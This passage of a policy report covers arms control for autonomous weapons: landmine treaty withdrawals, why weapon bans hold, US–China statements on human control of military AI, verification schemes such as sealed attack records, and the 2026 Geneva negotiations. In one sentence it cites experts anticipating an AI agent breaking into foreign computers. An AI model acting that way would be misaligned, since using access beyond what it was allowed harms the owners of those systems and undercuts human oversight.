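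On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. According to Baltic Sentinel, they argued that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their countries had to consider every measure to strengthen deterrence. *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, 2025) gives much the same reason and adds that Finland still supports the treaty's humanitarian goals.

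The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, more than a quarter of the number that the treaty's members have destroyed in total. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend" the treaty until the war ended. The other parties rejected this in December because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones. The treaty still legally binds Ukraine but has done little to restrain it.

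A clause that stops states from leaving a treaty in wartime also means that a government expecting an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace, before it knows whether it will need the weapon. Finland and Poland could not have waited to see whether Russia attacked before leaving. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same clause would probably face early exits too, but without the clause a state could give notice in the middle of a war.

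The five states that have so far withdrawn from the landmine treaty all border Russia, Belarus or both, but Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. Lebanon joined the treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). This is some evidence that threatened states don't always abandon limits, although Lebanon gave up less than Finland did. Lebanon said in 2009 that it had never produced or exported such mines, and it is heavily contaminated by them.

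Other governments did little to penalize states for leaving the treaty. At their meeting in December 2025, the remaining parties expressed "regret". Abramson reports that New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American states, complained that this was too weak.

The withdrawals are the best evidence for the claim about great powers. For roughly 13 to 22 years, each of the five countries that left had accepted a ban that Russia had not joined, but only while it thought an invasion unlikely. Such treaties are still worth having, because they continue to bind more than 150 states. But a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would be weakest in the countries most likely to fight Russia.

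### Why some bans hold

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, a law professor and former US Army officer, distinguished weapons that states are willing to regulate from those they are not. The factors he considered include how effective a weapon is, whether armies have already deployed it, how notorious it is and whether doctors can treat the wounds. Blindness is permanent, which helped the case against lasers. The same argument gives little support to a ban on autonomous weapons, because a grenade causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a program guided it.

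Rebecca Crootof's *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) argues that a ban is more likely to succeed if armies can reach the same goal by other means, have not yet built the weapon into their forces and understand its effects. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow and if others can identify violations. Armies usually learn what a weapon does by using it, so the second and third conditions often conflict. Blinding lasers met both because armies already knew the technology from other equipment. Crootof thought a ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely to succeed and recommended regulating them instead.

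In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive, argues that a ban's success depends mainly on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is and how many actors have to cooperate. He also found that simple, complete bans last better than complicated rules on use, because everyone can see what is forbidden. The 1936 protocol, with its conditions about lifeboats and weather, fits that pattern, though a simpler version would probably have failed too.

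All three emphasize military usefulness, and most of the cases support them. Landmines fit less well, because most governments gave them up even though armies all over the world used them and thought them useful. One explanation is that campaigners and mine victims had changed what governments considered acceptable. Another is that most of the states that joined the ban did not expect to need mines, and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that. Both explanations are probably partly right.

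Matthijs Maas put more emphasis on what people can change. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), he used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can bring about arms control. However, he considered assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate, because complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly are prone to accidents, such as those involving the Patriot, even when people are supposed to be in charge.

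Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns and concluded that the old strategy suits it poorly. Autonomy is harder to show to the public than a landmine because it is a function that many weapons can have. Armed forces also expect much more from autonomy than they ever did from blinding lasers.

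These accounts rest on few cases and were written after the outcome of each was known. That makes it easy to conclude that a weapon was useless just because its ban succeeded. Some armies must have seen a use for blinding lasers before the 1995 ban, because such weapons were built.

### Two limits on autonomous weapons compared

The table scores two proposals for autonomous weapons on six of these factors and, for comparison, a ban that has held and a rule that collapsed. A score of 2 means the factor helps the limit, 1 means its effect is mixed, and 0 means it works against the limit. The scores are rough judgements.

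| Factor | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Submarine rules, 1936 | Ban on weapons that target people | General duty of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces lose little | 2: other weapons do the job | 0: submarines must surface | 1: piloted drones can replace most, unless jammed | 1: depends on how strictly states read it |
| Weapon not yet in wide use | 2: few existed | 0: all major navies had them | 1: mines are common, such drones are not | 0: air defences have long fired automatically |
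| Clear line | 2: designed to blind | 2: rescue first | 2: a person triggers the attack | 0: "control" has no agreed meaning |
| Public revulsion | 2: strong | 1: strong, but faded in war | 2: strong | 1: the idea is abstract |
| Few actors must cooperate | 2: few makers | 2: a handful of navies | 0: cheap drones and software | 0: cheap drones and software |
| Others can notice a breach | 1: injuries show, intent may not | 2: sinkings were obvious | 0: a piloted drone looks the same | 0: control leaves little trace |
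| Total | 11 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The total scores can be misleading. The submarine rules score higher than the ban on weapons that target people, but they failed on the first day of the war. A single zero in the top row was enough to make them fail, because in wartime a large military loss can outweigh all the other factors.

The prospects of the ban on targeting people therefore depend on whether its score in the top row stays at 1. An army that gives up the banned weapons can now still attack soldiers with piloted drones, including fibre-optic ones. If jamming improved and cables proved too short or too fragile, armies would lose much more by complying, and the ban would start to resemble the submarine rules. States could reduce this risk by joining before that happens, although the balloon ban shows that signing early is no guarantee.

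The ICRC's draft clause would also ban anti-personnel mines, because people trigger them. Poland and Finland, which have just left one treaty so they can have such mines again, could hardly accept another that forbids them. Exempting mines would make the ban easier to accept but harder to defend on principle, since a mine detects even less about its victim than a drone with a camera does.

The general duty of human control is vague, but an agreement containing it might last for decades, largely because it would demand little if each state could decide what it meant. The ICRC's more specific restrictions would be clearer but would constrain armed forces more. Breaches of either proposal would be hard to detect, so states' ability to check compliance matters more here than it did for submarines.

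### Nuclear weapons and the talks between the United States and China

The great powers have accepted human control most readily for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This limit was about as easy to agree on as a limit can be, because few states have the weapons, no leader wants software to start a nuclear war, and neither country had to give up anything it was known to possess.

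The statement is not binding, and it covers only the final decision. War on the Rocks points out that AI could still distort early warnings or steer advisers towards escalation. A president who decides on a false alarm is in the same position as the Patriot crew, with far more at stake. The article also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

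Nuclear powers have been less willing to accept the principle in a UN text. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control by a large majority, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A government may be willing to give a rival a one-sentence assurance but still object when other states write a text about its nuclear forces.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a wider dialogue about AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. The American summary mentioned an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the Chinese summary, AI "must be kept under human control". The passages that War on the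 Rocks quotes from the two summaries do not mention weapons.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or a cyberattack shutting down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The September agreement therefore concerns military matters if an accident threatens them, but it does not limit how either army uses AI in an attack.

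After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American account of their talks on AI went further than the Chinese one. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The same article quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, but so far Bessent is the only source for the agreement on military decisions.

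Even if both leaders agreed to it, the wording would allow a great deal. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name in a list is "involved". A government could also say that one drone attacking one lorry is not a "major" action, and carry out thousands of such attacks a month. According to The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed that the two governments define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government had adopted the idea when he published it in September.

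## Whether a rule on human control could be checked

Even if two governments defined human control the same way, each would still want to know whether the other's armed forces complied. Verification of compliance was a major point of contention when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, finds it striking that verification has played a much smaller part in the debate on autonomous weapons. He adds that governments have sometimes used the issue as a pretext for rejecting arms control.

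### One drone, two modes

A piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine with different software. If inspectors count 500 drones at a base, they still do not know how many can attack without human approval, and an update could change that number from none to 500 overnight. Inspectors could read the software if a state allowed it, but Altmann points out that the state could load a different version soon after they left. He therefore considers advance proof that a drone cannot attack autonomously "virtually impossible".

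A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 nuclear missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to argue that AI systems lack a comparable test.

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up soon. An American government commission on AI called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research into how it could be verified.

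### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking whether a person had ordered a particular attack instead of trying to prove that a weapon could not act alone. Their scheme works roughly like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
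2. When the operator gives the order, a device called a "glass box", whose hardware and software are public, computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired.
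4. The state keeps the full record, and an international organisation collects only the codes.
5. After a disputed strike, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash and compares the two codes.

If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack. If the order came before the shot, a human command could have caused the shot. The code on the weapon shows that the weapon and console were in contact. Altmann would let states wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. Inspectors could check randomly chosen attacks as well as those that looked suspicious.

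A matching hash does not prove that the original record was honest. A state could put a soldier in front of the camera to press a button whenever the software picked a target. The video would still show how long the soldier looked at each target, which would provide some evidence about the quality of the approval. A state could also use unregistered weapons without glass boxes, or claim that a fire had destroyed the records. Altmann concedes that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and test the equipment.

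Loitering munitions destroy their own records when they explode. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before the attack, but jamming could prevent this. If a drone with last-stage autonomy were jammed, the station would still have proof that an operator had chosen a lorry, but it might not have proof that the drone hit the same one.

The scheme assumes a person must order every attack, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles. The ICRC's proposed treaty would allow more autonomy, so under it the record could instead document the activation, including the target profile, area and time limit.

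### Inspecting bases, consoles and links

Inspectors would need to check the glass boxes, because a disconnected box records nothing. They could also compare the number of drones with the number of consoles and trained operators. If a unit has 20 consoles and its 200 drones attack at once, each reacting separately to what it meets, people are probably not steering them all. Regular base inspections and observation of military exercises would make it harder to train for autonomous attacks in secret. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale.

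Gubrud (2014) observes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator is presumably meant to act alone. A link is much weaker evidence of human control, since the weapon may also work without it.

CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from a Georgetown University think tank, suggests limiting software inspections to "verification zones". Inspectors would examine only the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as those governing the use of force. The state could keep its navigation and sensor software secret, but it could still change the inspected software afterwards. A design in which the targeting computer has no physical connection to the firing circuit would be harder to reverse, because someone would have to rewire each drone.

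### Tests, legal reviews and registers

States could agree on common tests and exchange the results of their legal reviews. This would reveal weapons that fail in known conditions, such as one whose sensor confuses buses with armoured vehicles at dusk. It would not detect cheating, since a state could submit one version for testing and field another. But reviews require a lot of money and technical skill, as Boulanin notes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, and states could still reduce the cost by working together.

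Software that learns is harder to check. GIGA distinguishes systems that stop learning before deployment from those that keep learning in the field. A review of the first kind remains useful as long as nobody changes the software, but the second kind may behave differently a month after its review without its operators noticing.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties every AI system to an identified legal person. Each system would carry machine-readable legal terms, which other software would check whenever the system acts, and the register could revoke the system's authority. The proposal is mainly for companies and governments, but its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. For weapons, a register could hold the hash of the approved software, so that the hash of any unapproved update would not match. But an army would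 be very unlikely to let a foreign body switch off its weapons in battle, and a national register would depend on the honesty of the state that ran it.

### Components and chips

Export controls can slow a buyer and show what it is trying to build. Existing controls cover some weapon platforms because of their range, speed or payload, such as those that can carry a heavy load over a long distance. iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), from an international panel of researchers, considers how controls could also focus on what makes autonomy possible, such as sensors, processors, software, training data and expertise. A buyer can evade such controls by using ordinary commercial parts. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, prefers the term "diffusion" to "proliferation" because the technology spreads from many sources at once. Controls will probably work better for specialised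 military sensors than for cameras and processors sold in any electronics shop.

A more ambitious idea is to build the check into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that can prove certain facts about what the chip is doing. A state might use it to show that its drones require a human in the loop. In a stricter version, the processor would block software that broke the rule.

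They call the military use of these chips "quite speculative" and list serious obstacles. Engineers would have to turn a legal rule into something a chip can test. A chip may not be able to tell whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs. If the chip only provides proof of compliance, the state can stop providing it at any time. If the chip enforces the rule, the state might replace it with an unrestricted one when war breaks out.

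Cryptographic proofs are not yet practical for checking a weapon's software in flight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which a data-centre chip took 803 seconds to prove that a language model had correctly produced one output. The recognition software on a drone can be much smaller than a language model, and a state could compute the proof after the attack.

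### Wreckage and behaviour in battle

Investigators can also look for violations on the battlefield. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should concentrate on detecting and punishing their use, because production is too easy to hide. Hobbyists, for example, have already built autonomous paintball guns at home.

Drones that react faster than a person could are probably autonomous, as are hundreds of drones that adapt together to events. If a captured drone cannot receive commands, that is strong evidence that it acted alone. A chip designed for AI is weak evidence of autonomy, because a piloted drone may use one to process images, but Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence against autonomy. That inference works for drones that recognise vehicles by camera, but not for simpler autonomous weapons such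 as the radar-seeking Harpy.

An armed force can fit a receiver it never uses, program a delay into the weapon's reactions, encrypt the data or have the drone destroy its memory on impact. Drones that fly a fixed GPS route together may look like an autonomous swarm even though people chose every target. Investigators therefore also need evidence such as flight logs, intercepted orders and training manuals. One piece of wreckage will rarely settle a dispute, but dozens from the same type of drone might.

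### Confidence-building measures

States that reject a treaty could still reassure one another. Altmann suggests that, even before a treaty is possible, they could seal records of attacks and leave the codes with a trusted intermediary, who would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. A state accused of an autonomous attack on a market could then use the recording in its defence. He also wants the parties to a ban to exchange photographs and dimensions of their uncrewed weapons and accept observers at exercises. States could take these steps without a ban too.

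These measures mainly detect inconsistencies, such as an undeclared drone in combat. A dishonest state could show observers only its piloted drones and publish only records that suit it. But the measures cost little and would provide practice with the equipment before any treaty required it.

### How much detection is enough

A state may keep a rule even if others would probably miss a breach, provided the penalty is large enough. In the earlier example of two states that fear each other, a state that drops human approval while the other keeps it gets 4 instead of 3. Let *q* be the probability that others detect this and *L* the state's loss if they do. Cheating is then worth 4 − *qL* on average, so the expected loss deters cheating when *qL* is greater than 1.

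| Probability of detection | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 |

A penalty of 5 is very large in an example where the results range from 1 to 4. The most obvious penalty is that the rival also drops human approval, which cuts the cheater's result from 4 to 2. That loss of 2 deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent.

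The penalty for cheating grows the longer it lasts. Suppose a state cheats for one year, and a rival that finds out refuses to restore human approval for several years. The cheater then gets 2 instead of 3 in each of those years. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the rival would have to refuse for more than five years for the expected penalty to exceed the gain from cheating. That threat might deter a government at peace, but one that fears losing a war next month will care little about it.

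Combining several weak methods can raise the probability of detection. If wreckage and audits of sealed records each have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a cheater, informants have a 5 per cent chance, and these chances are independent, the combined probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95), or 23 per cent. The penalty needed to deter cheating then falls to about 4.3 times the gain from it. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations. An informant could reveal that the operator in the video was there only for show, which could not be detected from a hash.

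Random audits are also much more likely to detect a routine breach than a rare one. Aarne and Petrie calculate the chance of finding a bad device in random samples of manufactured chips, and the same formula applies to attacks. If inspectors open a share *s* of all records and an unlawful attack is recognisable from its record, the chance of catching at least one of *n* such attacks is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If they open one record in a hundred, a single unlawful attack has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered. The chance of catching at least one rises to about 20 per cent after 22 unlawful attacks and 63 per cent after 100.

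States can raise the penalty by prosecuting commanders, refusing to sell components to the offender or buying weapons elsewhere. They could also treat a missing record as a breach, so that nobody gains by destroying evidence. But equipment breaks in war, so honest states would sometimes face false accusations. If the probability of a false accusation is *f*, complying is worth only 3 − *fL*, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*L* > 1. With 20 per cent detection and 5 per cent false accusations, the penalty must exceed 6.7 instead of 5. A missing record should therefore probably lead to an inspection before it counts as a breach.

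The gain from cheating can also change. If heavy jamming raised a side's result from 4 to 6 when it alone dropped human approval, the gain would be 3, and at 20 per cent detection the penalty would have to exceed 15 to deter it. A treaty that allowed last-stage autonomy would reduce the gain. Gubrud expects checks after the fact to deter cheating well enough, but whether they do depends on how much armed forces need what the treaty forbids.

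### Secrecy and treaties without inspectors

The most common objection is that no state will let foreigners examine its most secret weapons. Software can reveal which targets a drone recognises and how to deceive it. Sealed records avoid much of this problem, because inspectors normally see only hashes. But when inspectors open a record, even an old video may show how good a sensor is. Altmann expects states to give inspectors the originals to show that they comply, but says it is unknown whether states would also show the originals to the world or their own publics.

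Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect several weapons bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions rely mostly on national laws, reports by governments and a monitor run by campaigners. A treaty on autonomous weapons could start the same way.

The biological weapons treaty has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it as notoriously violated. The chemical weapons treaty allows any member to demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but none ever has. By contrast, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, though weaker earlier systems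 had failed significantly.

The deterrence condition helps explain the difference. Armies gave up little by forgoing blinding lasers, so even a small risk of embarrassment could outweigh the gain from cheating. Autonomous weapons offer a much larger advantage when communications are jammed or combat is fast. The laser protocol therefore shows that a treaty can work without inspectors, but it is weak evidence that a broad rule on human control could.

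### Which rules are easier to check

Rules differ in how much of the evidence outsiders can gather for themselves. The table compares six possible rules, starting with the easiest to check.

| Rule | What outsiders could find | What they would need from the user |
|---|---|---|
| No armed uncrewed vehicles | Weapon mounts and bomb bays | Access to bases |
| No autonomous attacks in towns | Where the strike happened | Proof of who chose the target |
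| No autonomous attacks on people | Who or what the weapon hit | Proof of who chose the target, and the target profile |
| A maximum flight time for autonomous weapons | Sometimes the launch and the strike | Exact times and a test of the timer |
| A person approves every attack | Wreckage, reaction speed, numbers | The sealed order |
| A person exercises adequate judgement | Very little | Screen recordings, time taken and refusals |

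Even when a rule bans autonomous attacks in certain places or on certain targets, it can be hard to prove that an attack was autonomous, because a piloted drone can hit the same house. States could make this easier to establish by declaring which types of weapon can attack autonomously. Any use of a declared type in a town would then count as autonomous unless the user produced a sealed order. Wreckage and its location would be enough to justify demanding that order. A state could leave a weapon off its list, but it would risk exposure each time an enemy recovered one.

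A rule that requires officers to use judgement is the hardest kind to check, because no recording shows what an officer was thinking. Negotiators could replace part of it with duties that leave a record, such as opening a second source of information before approving a strike or reviewing no more than a set number of targets per shift. An officer could still open the second source without reading it. Exercises with planted wrong targets would be a better test, and foreign observers could attend them and count how many the officers caught. The observers would learn how well those officers can check the software's proposals, but not whether anyone checked them before a particular strike.

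## What states agreed and refused in Geneva in 2026

In 2026, diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over what the rules should be and whether any should be binding. They had not yet reached the question of inspectors or sealed records, and their December 2025 draft left each state to investigate its own incidents.

The parties to the Geneva convention put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and set up the expert group in 2016, as Digital Watch records. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2023 it added that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. That November the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals in a "rolling text", and the group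 met formally for 30 days over three years to do this work, according to his report in a United Nations transcript.

### The text of 4 September

The chair dates the adoption of the final report to Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair had proposed before the last evening session to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom by which the final day officially continues until the work is done.

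UNODA lists the final report among the session's documents, but the details here come from drafts, the chair's explanations and statements governments made for the record. Delegates were still changing paragraphs on the last evening, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

#### Definition

The group kept a test based on what a system can do and did not adopt proposals based on its purpose or primary function. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself is therefore covered even if its maker sells it as a piloted aircraft. The chair's explanation suggests that the drone is also covered while a pilot is steering it, so investigators would not have to prove which mode was on before applying the rules.

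The exclusion for a "specific group of targets" that officers have picked out themselves is new since December. It fits awkwardly with a test based on the weapon's capability, because the exclusion depends on who chose the targets in a particular attack. The same drone could seem to fall inside the definition in one attack and outside it in another. The chair said only that states should read the sentences together.

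#### Prohibitions

The December draft, which the GGE on LAWS used as its starting point for 2026, contained three bans on the use of autonomous weapons. States could not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. They could not use an autonomous weapon if they were unable to anticipate and limit its effects in the circumstances. They also could not direct autonomous weapons at civilians.

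The chair confirmed that the final text contains prohibitions, but it is unclear whether they include the second ban. Paragraph 32 of the July draft appears to have contained that ban, and ICRC (2026) had singled out the paragraph as especially important. On the last afternoon, Turkey still listed a paragraph 32 among the "must" provisions. A week later, Brazil complained that the adopted text fell short on this point.

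None of the three bans in the December draft would protect soldiers from machines that target people. In a summary of its proposals, the ICRC (2026) listed a ban on such machines among the elements states would still have to add to any binding instrument.

#### Control and its measures

The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that armed forces use the weapons lawfully. The December draft listed five measures for this:

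- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself, for instance through learning during use
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
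- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military targets

In September, states disagreed about whether every autonomous weapon needs all such measures or whether states can choose among them. The ICRC said that every weapon needs all of them, though the details will vary, and that the draft set no maximum area or time. Canada replied that the measures are not existing obligations and need not all be applied together. In the same United Nations transcript, Bangladesh objected to phrases such as "can limit", which it feared would make safeguards optional. If Canada is right, an army could choose a time limit and leave out the means of switching the weapon off.

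#### Life cycle and accountability

Other provisions apply before and between attacks. Under the December draft, states were to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and reduce data bias and automation bias. The chair told the preparatory committee that the final measures are based on a requirement that people be able to understand how the weapon will behave in different circumstances.

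The text keeps the 2019 principle on accountability and requires a human chain of command. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru called these provisions major achievements and urged others to preserve them. The chair had shortened one accountability paragraph so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. This probably made the paragraph easier to accept but less useful to an investigator.

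### What changed after December

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention | Same capability, with an exclusion for a specific group that personnel have determined |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
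| Targets | "Military objects" | Apparently no limit to military objectives by nature |
| Understanding | States ensure that commanders and operators understand the weapon | States ensure that its use and effects can be understood |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", within their own obligations |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making, acquiring or passing on weapons that nobody can use lawfully | No such paragraph |
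| Design and development | Rules apply from the design stage | No such reference |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No such reference |

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He suggested that states could return to the matter in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted the lack of a rule on weapons diverted to someone other than the intended buyer. Without such a rule, the text does little to limit proliferation.

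Switzerland called that day's draft the minimum it needed and warned against further dilution. France, Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it, but the cuts continued. Armenia welcomed safeguards on reliability that Thursday, but by Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch, the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability, explainability or traceability.

These four terms are not in the December draft either. A United Nations transcript shows that Mexico had welcomed the "introduction" of three of them, so supporters gained them during 2026 and then lost them. Campaigners can fairly complain about the last two days, but on this point the final text is no weaker than the December draft.

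Human Rights Watch also says the text now covers only IHL instead of all international law, which may be a slight overstatement. The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase close to the convention's preamble, and Panama had argued in the debate that human rights law and custom also apply in war. But the phrase leaves out peacetime policing, which many supporters of a treaty want to cover.

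By December the draft no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature. It used the term "military objects", which is loose enough that it could include a lorry that soldiers have requisitioned. In September the ICRC asked the group to restore the stricter term from an earlier version, along with the limit on the number of attacks, which had dropped out of the chair's proposals. The request for the stricter term seems to have failed.

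Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times says that the United States wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgement. Austria referred only to "a few delegations" that had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### How the new wording changes control

The word "human" describes both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only the second in "control and human judgement", so under the second wording a machine or a technical barrier can provide the control.

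Suppose an officer sends a munition to hunt for radars in a marked area for twenty minutes, and its software turns it back at the boundary. She has used her judgement under either wording, because she chose the area, the time and the target profile. Under the old wording a critic could still ask which human was in control in the nineteenth minute, whereas under the new wording a government can answer that the boundary and the timer provided the control.

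Israel supported the change for roughly this reason. Its delegate said the old pairing encouraged people to read it as continuous human control over the operation, whereas people can also exercise judgement during design, planning and activation. Britain argued that the controls people impose during use are only one part of a larger set, and that the essential point is for humans to make the legal judgements. Singapore objected to a related proposal that humans keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the operation. It considered this impossible to put into practice because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond.

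The ICRC partly agreed, telling the group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh feared that because the draft allowed humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly", their involvement would become remote or merely procedural.

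The new wording does little harm for a short mission over empty sea. It matters more when a munition loiters over a town for hours, because preset limits on area and time cannot adjust when a school lets out, and the best safeguard may be a person who can call the weapon back. A government that wants to rely on a judgement made hours earlier now has a text, adopted by consensus, that fits its argument better than the previous draft did.

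### The Review Conference in November

The expert group recommended to the Review Conference, which meets every five years, that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

#### What governments wanted

Austria told the preparatory committee in September that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. It wanted to use the elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions and warned that taking the subject to other forums would be counterproductive.

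Several important states took positions between them. Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support but did not say it should lead to a treaty. A year earlier, it had not joined 42 states in a statement declaring the draft ready for formal negotiations. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members had joined, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36. In September 2026, France reminded delegates that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it was describing the group's existing task and did not withdraw its support for moving to formal negotiations.

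China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. That position is consistent with either a protocol or several more years of talks. Peru's ambassador had to be impartial in November because he was to chair the committee responsible for autonomous weapons.

The proposals differed in speed and legal form. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, as Khaama Press reports. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines.

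#### The week of 16 November

Russia delayed the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda, according to the NPR report on APR. InfoCom, a Greek news site, cites diplomats who said Russian objections to the procedural rules led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. The parties had also struggled with their 2025 annual meeting. They cut it from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reports.

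The delay also left part of the conference's ordinary work undone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the procedural disputes had prevented states from reviewing how they carry out the convention, at a time when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

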